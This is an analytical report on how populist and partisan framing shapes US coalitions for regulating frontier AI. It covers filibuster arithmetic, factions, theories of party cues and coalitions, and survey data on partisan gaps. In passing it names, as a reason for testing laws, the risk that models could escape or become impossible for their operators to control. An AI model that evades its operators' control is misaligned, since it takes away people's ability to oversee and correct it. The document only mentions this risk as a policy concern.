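# How populist and partisan framing affects coalition-building on AI regulation

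## What has to be agreed, who has to agree, and the terms used

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a small number of developers make them. Legislators have proposed rules for these models because they could cause large-scale harm by helping people build biological or nuclear weapons, enabling serious cyberattacks, or becoming impossible for their operators to control. As of early December 2026, the United States still has no comprehensive federal law governing them. Members of both parties have introduced bills, and Democrats have just won both chambers of Congress in an election in which AI was an issue.

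Passing such a law requires agreement among members of rival parties, who often distrust one another. The way they talk about AI may make agreement easier or harder. A senator can present a testing requirement as a safeguard against bioweapons, as a defence of ordinary people against Silicon Valley, or as a rebuke to the other party. Even if the text of the requirement is identical each time, the choice of framing would probably change which colleagues are willing to vote for it.

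### The ladder of rules

Proposals for frontier AI range from arrangements a developer can leave to rules requiring it to get permission before it acts. The table orders them by how much control the developer gives up.

| Rule | What the developer must do | Who must consent |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary tests | Give outside or government testers access to a model, on terms it has accepted | The developer and the tester |
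| Published safety plan | Set out in public how it assesses and limits severe risks | A state legislature and governor, or Congress and the president |
| Incident reporting | Tell a public office, within a fixed time, when something has gone wrong | Lawmakers, who must also agree on what counts as an incident |
| Independent audits | Open its records and practices to an outside examiner | Lawmakers, who must also settle who may audit and who reads the findings |
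| Power to halt a release | Hold back or withdraw a model when an official orders it | In current proposals, Congress and the president |
| Licensing | Obtain permission from a public body before it trains or releases a model | Congress and the president, and then the licensing body, model by model |

Utah's HB 286, a 2026 bill by the Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, is a representative example of the lower half. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), it covered developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, with the heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million a year. These large developers would have had to publish a safety plan. Safety incidents would have had to be reported to a state office within 15 days, and whistleblowers could have sued. The bill did not become law.

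The main proposals for stricter measures are federal. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, combines incident reports and independent audits with a power to halt. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes an "emergency order" that would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or even internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. Senate negotiators have discussed a comparable power. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters account of a draft that would let the government block certain releases and let the company challenge the decision in federal court. That account came from aides, a lobbyist and a person familiar with the talks, when no text had been published.

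A power to halt and a licensing requirement can both keep an AI model off the market, but they differ in the default. Under a power to halt, a developer can release a model unless an official finds grounds to stop it, and the official has to defend that finding. Licensing bars release until a public body approves the model, so the developer bears every delay. In May 2026, more than 60 allies of President Trump asked for something close to licensing in a letter that the conservative group Humans First organised. Straight Arrow's *Populists on the left and right see AI as a threat* reports that they wanted mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful systems before release. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, goes further. It would bar the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development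 until a federal agency exists to guard the public against AI risks.

Almost every rule in the table depends on a shared testing standard that specifies which safety tests a frontier model must undergo, who runs them and who sees the results. Without one, a developer can base its published safety plan on whichever tests it prefers, and an official with the power to halt has little basis for an order. Stan reports that the dispute in the Senate talks was about who runs the tests, and that Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the negotiations, insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test models.

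### Votes, vetoes and the states

A federal law needs a majority in the House, in practice 60 of 100 senators, and the president's signature. The Senate's rules let senators debate most bills without limit, so opponents can keep a bill from reaching a vote (a filibuster). Ending debate (cloture) takes three-fifths of all senators. The Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate* points out that most bills face two possible filibusters, one on the motion to take up the bill and another on the bill itself, and that the mere prospect of a filibuster can push a bill's supporters into changes they dislike. Mesa (2026) explains in *Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle* that a senator can now simply object instead of speaking through the night, and 41 senators can block what a majority wants.

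According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats to the Republicans' 44, and at least 259 House seats to 173, in the Congress that meets in January 2027. Senate Democrats will be four votes short of the 60 needed for cloture.

A reconciliation bill, which changes spending and tax law to meet the targets in a budget resolution, needs no cloture vote because debate on it has a time limit. But the Byrd rule restricts what the bill can contain. The Congressional Research Service's *The Senate's Byrd Rule* (2025) lists six kinds of "extraneous" matter, including provisions that change neither spending nor revenue and provisions whose budget effects are "merely incidental" to their other purposes. Any senator may object to such a provision, and if the presiding officer agrees, it is removed unless 60 senators vote to keep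 it. A duty to test models or report incidents would very likely be removed this way, though a tax on AI companies might survive.

Democrats could also abolish the filibuster, since a simple majority of 51 senators can set a new precedent. The progressive group Indivisible has demanded that they do it on the first day of the session, according to Anews' *As US Democrats look to next era, the veto and the filibuster await* (2026). The Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, has not committed to doing so. Even without the filibuster, Trump could still veto an AI bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everybody votes. A party-line bill now needs four Republican senators to get past the filibuster, but overriding a veto would take eleven, along with about thirty Republicans in the House. So for the next two years, a federal rule on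 frontier AI needs either Trump's consent or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

These thresholds favour opponents of a proposal. A blocking coalition, a group large enough to defeat a proposal, can hold together without agreeing on an alternative, while the members of an enacting coalition have to agree on a text. When the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, the senators in the majority did not have to agree on what an AI law should contain.

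That vote concerned preemption, a federal law's displacement of state laws on the same matter. Preemption brings states into any federal bargain because several of them already regulate AI and industry would like them to stop. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Trahan proposed to turn this into floor preemption, which displaces only state laws weaker than the federal one. The original clause would have prevented Utah from enacting the core of Fiefia's bill, whereas a floor would allow it if Utah's duties were more protective than the federal ones.

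A floor is a problem for industry because companies might still face different rules in different states. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a panel on 1 December at which Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, said that the goal was a harmonised national approach and that inconsistent rules weigh most on small firms. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. Fiefia would leave fraud, deepfakes and children's safety to the states and give catastrophic risk to the federal government. These three positions leave room for agreement. A federal law strict enough to satisfy Butler would give states less reason to add their own, which is much of what Schruers says he wants.

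Neither Schruers nor Butler has a vote in Congress, and nor do developers or civil society in general. Developers matter because they have the models and most of the knowledge of how to test them, and can lobby and sue. Advocacy groups, unions and campaigners can make a yes vote safe or damaging for a politician.

### Terms for the politics

Robert Entman's *Framing* (1993) defines framing as selecting some aspects of a situation and making them more salient in order to promote a particular view of the problem, its causes and its remedy. When Steve Bannon, the former White House strategist, calls the heads of the leading AI firms the "four horsemen of the apocalypse" (quoted in Mint's *MAGA is divided over the promise and perils of AI*), he focuses attention on a handful of executives over other aspects of AI.

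Cas Mudde, in *The Populist Zeitgeist* (2004), defined populism as a thin ideology that divides society into a pure people and a corrupt elite and holds that politics should express the people's general will. By "thin" he meant that it settles few other questions, so politicians on the left and right can both attach it to their programmes. Populist framing presents an issue as a conflict between the people and a corrupt elite, as Bannon does when he calls the technology executives around Trump "broligarchs". Populist framing of AI need not be hostile to the technology. *AI Populism is Coming*, by a commentator writing as savageminds, argues that the politically serious version will use anxiety about AI to win power for a programme that claims to defend working people and includes retraining and a share of the productivity gains.

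Partisan framing presents a position as belonging to one party or as directed against the other. It often relies on a party cue, which is information that a party or its leader supports or opposes a policy. In February 2026, for example, the White House wrote to the Republican leader of Utah's Senate that Fiefia's measure was "an unfixable bill". Republican legislators who had never read the measure could then tell that their party's president opposed it.

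For coalition-building, the important difference between populist and partisan framing is who the opponent is. Populist framing makes an elite the opponent, and members of both parties can oppose it. Casar and Bannon agree on very little, yet both attack the power of AI companies and want federal regulation, though Casar wants Congress and regulators to hold that power instead and Bannon wants the president to. Partisan framing makes the other party the opponent, and its members can hardly join the coalition without conceding the charge against them. It can unite one party, but no party has the 60 senators usually needed to pass a bill.

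In practice, populist and partisan framing are hard to separate. Leicht observes in *AI & Jobs* that Democrats can accuse Republicans of selling out workers to big tech, which turns the people-against-the-elite story into an attack on one party. Schumer concluded from the midterms that "populism and moderation are not mutually exclusive". A coalition that uses populist framing can also lose the cooperation of developers, which testing requires.

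Issue polarisation, which may follow once an issue becomes political, is growing distance between the parties' positions on a policy. If most Democrats came to favour licensing AI while most Republicans came to oppose any federal rule, that would be issue polarisation on AI. *Have Americans' Social Attitudes Become More Polarized?* (Paul DiMaggio, John Evans and Bethany Bryson, 1996) separates polarisation as a state (how far apart opinions are) from polarisation as a process (whether they are moving apart).

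Party sorting, as Matthew Levendusky used the term in *The Partisan Sort* (2009), is a closer match between people's party and their views. It can happen without opinion in the whole population becoming more extreme. Politicians' views on AI still look rather unsorted by party. Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Chris Murphy have a joint bill on liability for hacking by AI agents. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* counts Hawley among the AI sceptics on the right, together with the Republican governors of Florida and Utah, and describes AI as an issue on which politicians and voters "are still making up their minds". Sorting would mean that such Republicans changed their view or became rare.

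Affective polarisation is growing dislike of the other party's supporters, whatever their positions. In *Affect, Not Ideology* (2012), Shanto Iyengar, Gaurav Sood and Yphtach Lelkes argued for measuring it separately from disagreement over policy. A voter who favours independent audits but opposes an audit bill because its passage would please Democrats shows affective polarisation without any disagreement about AI.

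Moralisation is the process by which people come to see a preference as a matter of right and wrong. Paul Rozin described it in *The Process of Moralization* (1999), with smoking in America as a leading example. Some illustrators and writers seem to be coming to see the use of AI tools this way, as something a decent colleague would not do rather than a question of taste.

Moral sorting of actors means dividing the participants in a debate into good and bad camps, so that people judge a proposal by who backs it. Political science has no settled name for this. The nearest established idea is probably "political sectarianism" (Finkel and colleagues, 2020), a mixture of seeing opponents as alien, disliking them and thinking them immoral. For example, some AI safety advocates see the developer Anthropic as a hypocrite and others see it as the best hope, so an audit rule can gain or lose their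 support solely because Anthropic endorses it.

### A map of the factions

Party labels describe the AI debate badly, and several observers have tried to draw something better. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, a guide from the Higher Ground Institute that she updated three days after the midterms, distinguishes six groups:

- Tech Right: investors and technology executives who expect abundance from AI, think that regulation entrenches incumbents and helps China, and want one federal law to preempt the states.
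- AI Safety: people who think advanced AI could be catastrophic and want binding rules on frontier developers now, with both parties owning the issue.
- AI Ethics: a camp concerned with bias and discrimination, influential but without campaign money.
- AI Populists: progressives, unions and technology workers for whom the problem is who controls AI, and who want to make the industry's political money toxic.
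- MAGA Populists: Trump-aligned voters and politicians who distrust Big Tech and have turned against data centres.
- Pragmatists: those who work on the text of bills and stay out of campaigns.

This division of the field comes from one organisation, whose executive director, Gage, works in politics herself. Others divide it differently. NPR's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) also rejects the idea of two opposing sides and offers its own guide to who is who, while The American Conservative identifies three camps on the right alone.

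A coalition can agree on a slogan and then fall apart over draft legislation because its members use the same words to mean different things. An earlier edition of Gage's *The AI Factions* notes that "safety" means extinction risk to the AI Safety camp, bias to AI Ethics, child safety to MAGA supporters, and regulatory capture in disguise to the Tech Right. "Accountability" means model evaluations to one group, and antitrust cases and subpoenas to another.

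The groups also combine in unexpected ways. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) reports that Casar was looking for common ground on surveillance with libertarian Republicans, who are not a separate group in Gage's list of six. It also cites people familiar with the administration who said that nobody in the group behind the Humans First letter had any influence in the White House.

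## What theory predicts about framing and coalitions

When the White House called Doug Fiefia's Utah bill "unfixable", Republican legislators gained a reason to vote against it that was unrelated to its text. Political scientists and economists have several theories about when such reasons outweigh a legislator's own view of a policy, and how people who disagree on most things end up voting together. Most of these theories long predate frontier AI, so applying them to it takes some guesswork.

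### Party cues and motivated reasoning

Suppose legislators can place any AI rule on a scale of strictness that starts at 0, for no rule. One legislator's ideal is 0.3. The status quo is 0 and the bill in front of her is 0.5. If her loss is the square of a policy's distance from her ideal, she loses (0.5 − 0.3)² = 0.04 under the bill and (0 − 0.3)² = 0.09 under the status quo. The bill is stricter than she would like, but she still gains 0.05 by voting yes.

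Then her party's leader publicly opposes the bill. If she votes yes, she might now lose a committee seat, some donors or a safe primary. If she values that loss at more than 0.05, she votes no, even though she prefers the bill to the status quo.

The bill's sponsors can try to win her back by softening the text. If the cue lowers her utility from voting yes by 0.08, she will still vote for any bill between 0.2 and 0.4. If it lowers it by more than 0.09, she will reject even a bill written exactly to her taste, so the sponsors have to persuade the party leader to change position or at least keep quiet.

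A cue can also change her vote without any threat, through motivated reasoning, the tendency to judge evidence by whether it supports the conclusion one would like to reach. She would like to agree with her party, so she believes its account of the bill too readily. If she comes to think that the bill's strictness is above 0.6, she sees it as further from her ideal than the status quo and sincerely votes no. She also votes no if her ideal drifts below 0.25. This can probably happen easily with frontier AI, since few legislators can check a claim about model testing for themselves. A trusted technical witness could correct a mistaken reading of the bill but could not protect her from a primary challenge. Survey experiments help separate the effect of motivated reasoning from that of electoral threat because the respondents have no seat to lose.

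### How a party comes to hold a position

Carmines and Stimson (1986), in *On the Structure and Sequence of Issue Evolution*, described how an issue comes to divide the parties. First, the two parties' politicians take visibly different positions, and voters notice. Voters who care about the issue then begin to like one party more and the other less because of it. Voters' party affiliations and their views on the issue line up only after that. On this account, one letter from the White House is not enough to make AI a party issue.

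Carmines and Stimson studied racial desegregation, comparing roll-call votes in Congress from 1945 to 1980 with national election surveys. The parties in the Senate began to switch positions on race in 1959, after liberal Democrats had replaced many racially liberal northern Republicans. Yet in 1960, 56% of voters saw no difference between the parties on fair treatment for black Americans in jobs and housing, and the rest split almost evenly. Ordinary Democrats and Republicans started to diverge in 1963. In their statistical model, shifts in the Senate predicted shifts among voters four years later. Knowing where the parties stood had no separate effect once the model accounted for how people felt about the parties. The gap among voters also kept growing through the 1970s, when race was no longer prominent on the political agenda.

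Carmines and Stimson thought that the model would hold for other issues and other countries. But they picked desegregation because it was the issue most likely to have realigned the parties, and their yearly figures for voters rest on only 15 surveys, so the four-year lag may well not carry over to AI. They also believed that voters ignore most cues and that nobody can predict which ones will take hold. The model's order of events is more useful. If it holds for AI, the parties will divide in roll-call votes before they divide in polls, and legislators will have some time to pass a bipartisan bill before their own voters come to resent it. It would count against the model if voters divided by party over AI while their representatives still voted together.

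Parties also have a reason to frame a new issue in terms of problems they are already trusted to handle. In *Issue Ownership in Presidential Elections, with a 1980 Case Study*, Petrocik (1996) argued that candidates stress the problems their party has a reputation for handling well. On this view, campaigns matter because they influence which problems voters have in mind when they choose. He found that candidates in the presidential elections from 1960 to 1992 did stress different problems, and that results followed voters' concerns.

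Neither party has a long record on AI, so both can link it to older issues. A Democrat can present a testing law as consumer protection, while a Republican can present it as a defence against China. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) found in *How New Issues Become Polarized* that there was less room for cross-party AI bills in the states as AI became tied to issues that one party already owned, one of four "partisan triggers" they describe. Ownership may also make a party less keen to settle the issue. If the party gains votes whenever AI is in the news, passing a joint law would mean sharing the credit and losing a campaign issue.

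### Who joins the fight

Schattschneider (1957), in *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope*, argued that the outcome of a political fight depends heavily on who gets drawn into it. When a third person intervenes in a fight between two others, the fight changes no matter what the third person does. Keeping a conflict private can settle it in advance, because the relative strength of the sides is already known. People who lose a private conflict therefore have reason to appeal to public authority and bring in others.

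Voluntary testing is a private affair of this kind, between a developer and a tester it has agreed to work with. An advocate who thinks the tests are too weak has little leverage over either of them. She can gain more by telling parents, illustrators and people who live near data centres that the same companies are harming them too. Schattschneider thought that delay widens a conflict by creating occasions for agitation, so a filibuster that stalls a testing bill for two years also gives campaigners that time to recruit.

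But her new allies bring their own priorities, and a wider fight is more easily absorbed into a bigger one. Schattschneider thought that intense conflicts displace weaker ones, and that the greatest danger to any cause is a larger, unrelated conflict that captures the public's attention and loyalty. In the United States, that would most likely be the conflict between the parties. Once a dispute over who runs safety tests becomes part of the struggle between Trump and the Democrats, many people will take sides on it according to how they feel about Trump. Schattschneider offered this as a way of looking at politics that nobody could prove, and it is easier to use for explaining past conflicts than for predicting new ones.

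Paul Sabatier's *An Advocacy Coalition Framework of Policy Change* (1988) deals with policymaking over a decade or more, with a focus on people who stay involved in policy disputes for years. The textbook chapter *Advocacy Coalitions* quotes his definition of an advocacy coalition as officials, researchers, interest-group leaders and others who share basic values and a view of what causes the problem, and who coordinate their activity over time. *The Advocacy Coalition Framework*, by Sabatier and Weible, describes the approach as one for problems with conflicting goals, technical disputes and several levels of government. That description fits frontier AI fairly well.

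Many of the people who oppose a federal ban on state AI laws do not form a coalition by Sabatier's definition. The AI Safety camp fears catastrophe, while MAGA Populists distrust Big Tech and dislike data centres. They can vote the same way on one bill without sharing the values and the view of the problem that would help them write the next one. That may change, since the subject is new. Jacobson and colleagues point out that coalitions around a new problem are barely distinct from one another, which leaves room for unusual alliances and compromise.

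### Bootleggers and Baptists

According to a later chapter on Sabatier's article, his premise is that people engage in politics to act on their beliefs rather than their simple material interests. Bruce Yandle (1983), in *Bootleggers and Baptists*, argued that laws often pass when beliefs and material interests both favor them. As a government economist in the 1970s, he reviewed proposed federal regulations and was surprised to meet industry representatives who feared he might succeed in eliminating costly rules. He came to think that the rules protected their firms from competition.

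Yandle's example is the law that closes bars on Sundays. Baptists lobby for it because they object to drinking. Bootleggers support it because they can sell liquor while the bars are shut. The two groups do not have to meet, or agree on anything except the law, and regulators are content because the law is easy to administer. He thought such alliances do best when the "solution" to a broad public concern also moves money towards an organised group.

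For a shared testing standard, the Baptists would be the groups that fear catastrophic harm. The bootleggers would be large developers that can easily afford the tests and would not mind smaller rivals having to pay for them too, or that want one federal law instead of many state laws. The Tech Right already suspects this when it says regulation entrenches incumbents.

Yandle's theory explains better than the others how a law gets enacted, because it shows why groups with different motives would support the same text. Populist framing threatens this kind of alliance. If an advocacy group's members come to see the developers as corrupt, its leaders will find it hard to support a bill that the developers also support, even if the group has wanted that bill for years.

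Yandle meant his theory of these alliances to explain why governments adopt needlessly expensive rules and why those rules are so hard to repeal. Even if such an alliance could pass an AI law, that would not show the law was worth having. He later called the theory "perhaps novel but crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a working paper that draws on its author's years in government, adds that the kind of moral argument that wins can vary dramatically from one administration to the next. A testing rule might therefore need a different public justification under Trump than under his successor.

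### A common adversary

Ernesto Laclau (2005), in *Populism*, tried to explain how people with very different demands come to act together. He starts with a neighbourhood that asks city hall for a bus route. If city hall provides one, the matter ends there, and nobody has questioned its right to decide. If it refuses, and requests about housing, schools and water also go unanswered, the neighbours now have in common that the same authority has turned them all away. Each demand begins to stand for the others as well as for itself, forming what Laclau calls an equivalential chain. The chain needs a named enemy, such as "the establishment", and a demand or symbol that can represent all the others.

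Many demands about AI could form such a chain. A family near a data centre wants a lower electricity bill, an illustrator wants to be paid for her work, a parent wants limits on chatbots, and a researcher wants tests for dangerous capabilities. No single policy would satisfy them all, but they can all be angry with Big Tech.

Laclau thought that the common symbol loses content as the chain of demands grows. He did not consider this a defect, since a vague symbol can unite more people. But it is a serious problem for anyone drafting a law, because each faction can read its own policy into a word like "accountability". Political opponents can also adopt the symbols. In Laclau's example, George Wallace and the religious right later used the radical language of the New Deal.

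Opponents can break the chain by meeting its demands one at a time. An industry that wants preemption could offer to exempt state laws on child safety, which might lead some groups to leave the opposition. The sponsor of a testing bill could win votes in the same way. Some chains never form properly. Laclau blames the failure of the American farmers' movement in the late nineteenth century on the difficulty of uniting black and white farmers, distrust between farmers and urban workers, and southern farmers' loyalty to the Democratic Party. Party loyalty is also an obvious obstacle to an alliance against AI companies.

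Mudde is more pessimistic about such an alliance once it has to bargain. Populism, he writes in *The Populist Zeitgeist* (2004), is "moralistic rather than programmatic". Populists see their opponents as evil, not just as people with different priorities, so compromise "corrupts". A senator who has told voters that AI executives are corrupt will struggle to explain why she gave them a clause they had asked for, and her supporters may see an ordinary concession as a betrayal.

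This claim applies to populism in its pure form, and it follows from Mudde's definition rather than from a study of negotiations. Many politicians use populist language without holding the populist worldview, and Mudde gives Tony Blair as an example of populism in the mainstream. He also denies that populists must oppose rule by experts. The Social Credit movement in Canada wanted the people to set the broad aims of policy and experts to work out the means. Populist voters could perhaps accept a testing standard run by government scientists on the same terms, if they did not think the scientists worked for AI companies.

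### Four blocs and sixty votes

A hypothetical chamber of 100 seats shows how these theories apply to a vote count. A bill needs 60 votes, as most bills do in the Senate. Progressive populists hold 25 seats, the centre-left 22, conservative populists 13 and business conservatives 40.

| Proposal | Votes for | Votes against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal ban on state AI laws | 40: business conservatives | 60: everyone else | Fails, 20 votes short |
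| Federal licensing agency | 47: progressive populists and centre-left | 53: conservative populists and business conservatives | Fails, 13 votes short |
| Deal between business conservatives and the centre-left | 62 | 38: both populist blocs | Passes, with two votes to spare |

The ban's opponents have 60 votes and need only 41 to block a bill, so they could lose 19 and still win. Progressive populists may oppose the ban because it frees companies from regulation, and conservative populists because it takes power from the states.

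After this success, the same three blocs try to write a law. The progressive populists propose a licensing agency, and the conservative populists leave the coalition because they dislike a new federal bureaucracy even more than they dislike the companies. That leaves 47 votes. If they had stayed, the coalition would have had exactly 60, and any single member could have blocked the bill or demanded concessions for supporting it.

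Business conservatives and the centre-left could instead trade mandatory testing for some preemption of state laws. They have 62 votes, so the deal fails if three members defect. The two populist blocs have 38 votes between them and need only those three to block it. Their easiest tactic is to call the deal a sell-out to Big Tech and direct that charge at the most nervous members of the centre-left. If those members gain as little from the bill as the legislator with the ideal of 0.3 did, a small penalty will make them defect.

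### Blocking, enacting and public anger

Together, these theories suggest that populist framing helps coalitions block bills more than it helps them pass bills. A shared adversary is enough to unite people against a bill, but to pass one they must choose between their demands. Passing a bill also usually requires concessions and commercial allies, which populist framing makes harder to defend.

Compared with framing the same bill in terms of bioweapons, for example, populist framing should help a campaign to defeat the bill more than a campaign to pass it. The example of the four blocs is not evidence for this prediction, because a 60-vote rule makes blocking easier than enacting under any framing.

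The main counter-argument is that rules on frontier AI fail because politicians face no political consequences for inaction, and that public anger creates those consequences. Schattschneider's account supports this, since it holds that people who are losing a private conflict get the government to act by drawing more people into it. Econlib's *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* notes that voters do not appear in Yandle's original article and describes them as the most important group that anger motivates.

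Voters' anger can be added to the party-cue calculation as a penalty for voting no. If the legislator with an ideal of 0.3 expects that penalty to be 0.04, the penalty for defying her party's cue has to exceed 0.09, rather than 0.05, to change her vote. A business conservative with an ideal of 0.1 is harder to move. His loss is 0.16 under the bill at 0.5 and only 0.01 under the status quo, so voters would have to impose a penalty of more than 0.15 for a no vote. But under a mild bill at 0.2 his loss is 0.01, the same as under the status quo, so the slightest pressure would win him over.

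Voters' anger therefore pushes legislators to agree on a law most easily when the law is weak. Mudde's objection matters here because this works only if angry voters accept a weak law as better than none. If they punish a legislator just as severely for a weak law as for no law, she no longer has any reason to compromise. So the disagreement is largely about whether angry voters punish inaction or concessions.

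The prediction would be doubtful if populist campaigns passed binding rules about as often as other campaigns for comparable bills, and if populist legislators voted for the negotiated texts. One law passed during a period of public anger would be weak evidence against it, because the law might have passed anyway. Stronger evidence would be holdouts facing pressure from their constituents and then accepting terms they had previously refused.

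The counter-argument would look weak if years of public anger at AI companies defeated several bills but produced none that 60 senators could support, particularly if talks kept collapsing because populist allies attacked the concessions. It would also look weak if legislators who had done nothing about AI kept their seats as easily as those who had acted.

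## What opinion surveys show about party differences

Carmines and Stimson argue that voters divide over a new issue only after politicians do. Polls differ on whether American voters have begun to divide over AI. Axios' *GOP embraces AI over Dems* (2026) described Republicans warming to the industry while Democrats cooled on it. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI and its impact* (2026) reported that Democrats used to be the less worried party. Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (2026) reported that the two parties largely agree on regulation.

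All three can be right, because the pollsters asked about different things. Concern is how worried people are about AI. Support is whether they favour a rule, such as a government review before release. Trust is whether they expect those who would enforce or have to obey the rule to behave properly. A voter can be worried about AI and want a testing law, but oppose giving the testing power to an administration she dislikes.

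The table compares the three using figures from 2026. The question on formal review comes from the AI Policy Institute, a Washington group that favours stronger regulation, and appeared in the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) measured confidence in the government. The comparison of Kamala Harris with Donald Trump is from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026).

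| Quantity | What respondents said | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew Research Center, June) | 56% | 49% | 7 |
| Support | Favour a formal government review of the most advanced models before wide release (Fort Worth Star-Telegram, June) | 76% | 64% | 12 |
| Trust | Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively (Gottfried and colleagues, February) | 74% | 61% | 13 |
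| Trust | Harris would have done better than Trump on AI regulation (Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March) | 73% | 8% | 65 |

Most Democrats and most Republicans give the same answer about the rule. They give opposite answers once the question names two politicians.

### Concern about AI

In 2021, 45% of Republicans told Pew that they were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 31% of Democrats. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports figures of 50% and 51% from a June 2025 survey of 5,023 adults. A year later, the share was 7 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans, a wider gap than in 2025 but narrower than the 14-point gap in 2021.

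Between 2023 and 2026, concern about AI rose from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans, while moderates in both parties hardly changed. This looks like an early stage of party sorting, since strong partisans are usually the first to notice what their leaders think. But Pew Research Center did not test why people changed their minds, and Democrats may have been reacting to something other than Trump. The share of Democrats who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 58% to 75% in two years, while the share of Republicans stayed at around 70%.

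The party gap is wider on questions about the pace of AI. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, in which about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. In July, YouGov had found 68% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans saying the same. Concern may have become more partisan as the midterms approached. The answer options may also explain the difference, because almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll chose one of three speeds, whereas about a tenth of YouGov's respondents did not.

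The partisan gap also varies by type of harm. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports results from an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos. Majorities in every partisan group saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure computer systems. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to see a high risk of human extinction (40% to 24%) and greater economic inequality (66% to 36%).

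Hacking therefore looks like the easiest of these arguments for the sponsor of a testing law to make to both parties, and inequality the hardest. This is a problem for a populist campaign whose main complaint is that AI will enrich a few people at everyone else's expense. But ten months earlier, Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported that more than four in ten voters in each party expected AI to widen the income gap, and called the agreement rare. Fox asked what people expected, while the October poll asked whether the risk was high, so it is hard to know how much of the difference reflects a change in opinion.

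### Support for a rule

The strongest evidence of agreement comes from a survey that the Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland ran in July and August 2025. Unlike most surveys, it gave its 1,202 adult respondents a briefing on several proposals, then arguments for and against each one, before asking their opinion. Experts from both sides had reviewed the material. *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats wanted AI programs to pass a government test before use, and that 82% of Republicans and 78% of Democrats wanted government audits of programs already in use. Overall support for the test had barely changed since March 2024, when it was 81%.

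The survey asked about a test for AI that makes decisions about people's lives, in fields such as hiring, banking and healthcare. The test would check for bias, security holes and breaches of regulations. A frontier testing law would focus more on whether a model could help somebody build a weapon or escape its operators' control. People who want a hiring program checked for bias would probably also want a frontier model checked for these more serious dangers, but the survey did not ask about that.

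The AI Policy Institute asked a question closer to the subject. On 10 and 11 June 2026, it asked 1,007 likely voters whether they would support requiring the most advanced models to go through a "formal review process" before wide release. The margin of error was 4.2 points for the whole sample and larger for each party. Eight days before the poll began, Trump had signed an order asking developers to submit their models for government review voluntarily, so some Republicans may have thought the question was about his scheme. Even so, the institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) says that voters as a whole preferred required review to voluntary review by 65% to 22%.

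In the same poll, the party gap grew as the question became more specific. According to Tech.co, 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans said the industry needed regulatory guardrails. When the question specified a formal review before release, support fell by 6 points among Democrats and 13 among Republicans. One poll is weak evidence for a general rule, but this pattern is what one would expect if some Republicans like the idea of safety more than a government procedure.

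The word "strict" also seems to divide the parties somewhat. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025) reports that in April 2025, 58% of Americans wanted the government to regulate AI strictly, including 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. The political scientists, at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, had expected a partisan divide but concluded that there was none, because party had no significant effect once they controlled for ideology, race, income and other characteristics. That conclusion is a little too strong, because ideology and party overlap so heavily that controlling for one removes much of the other's effect. A senator counting Republican votes in her state still faces the full 12-point difference.

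Party differences among officials can shrink as well as grow. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of about 500 county, municipal and township officials in 2022, before ChatGPT, and about 500 in 2023, after it. Support for regulating AI rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, which halved the gap from 32 points to 16. Party predicted officials' views on policy better than it predicted their expectations of what AI would do. The surveys are dated, since they predate Trump's second term, and local officials do not vote on federal bills.

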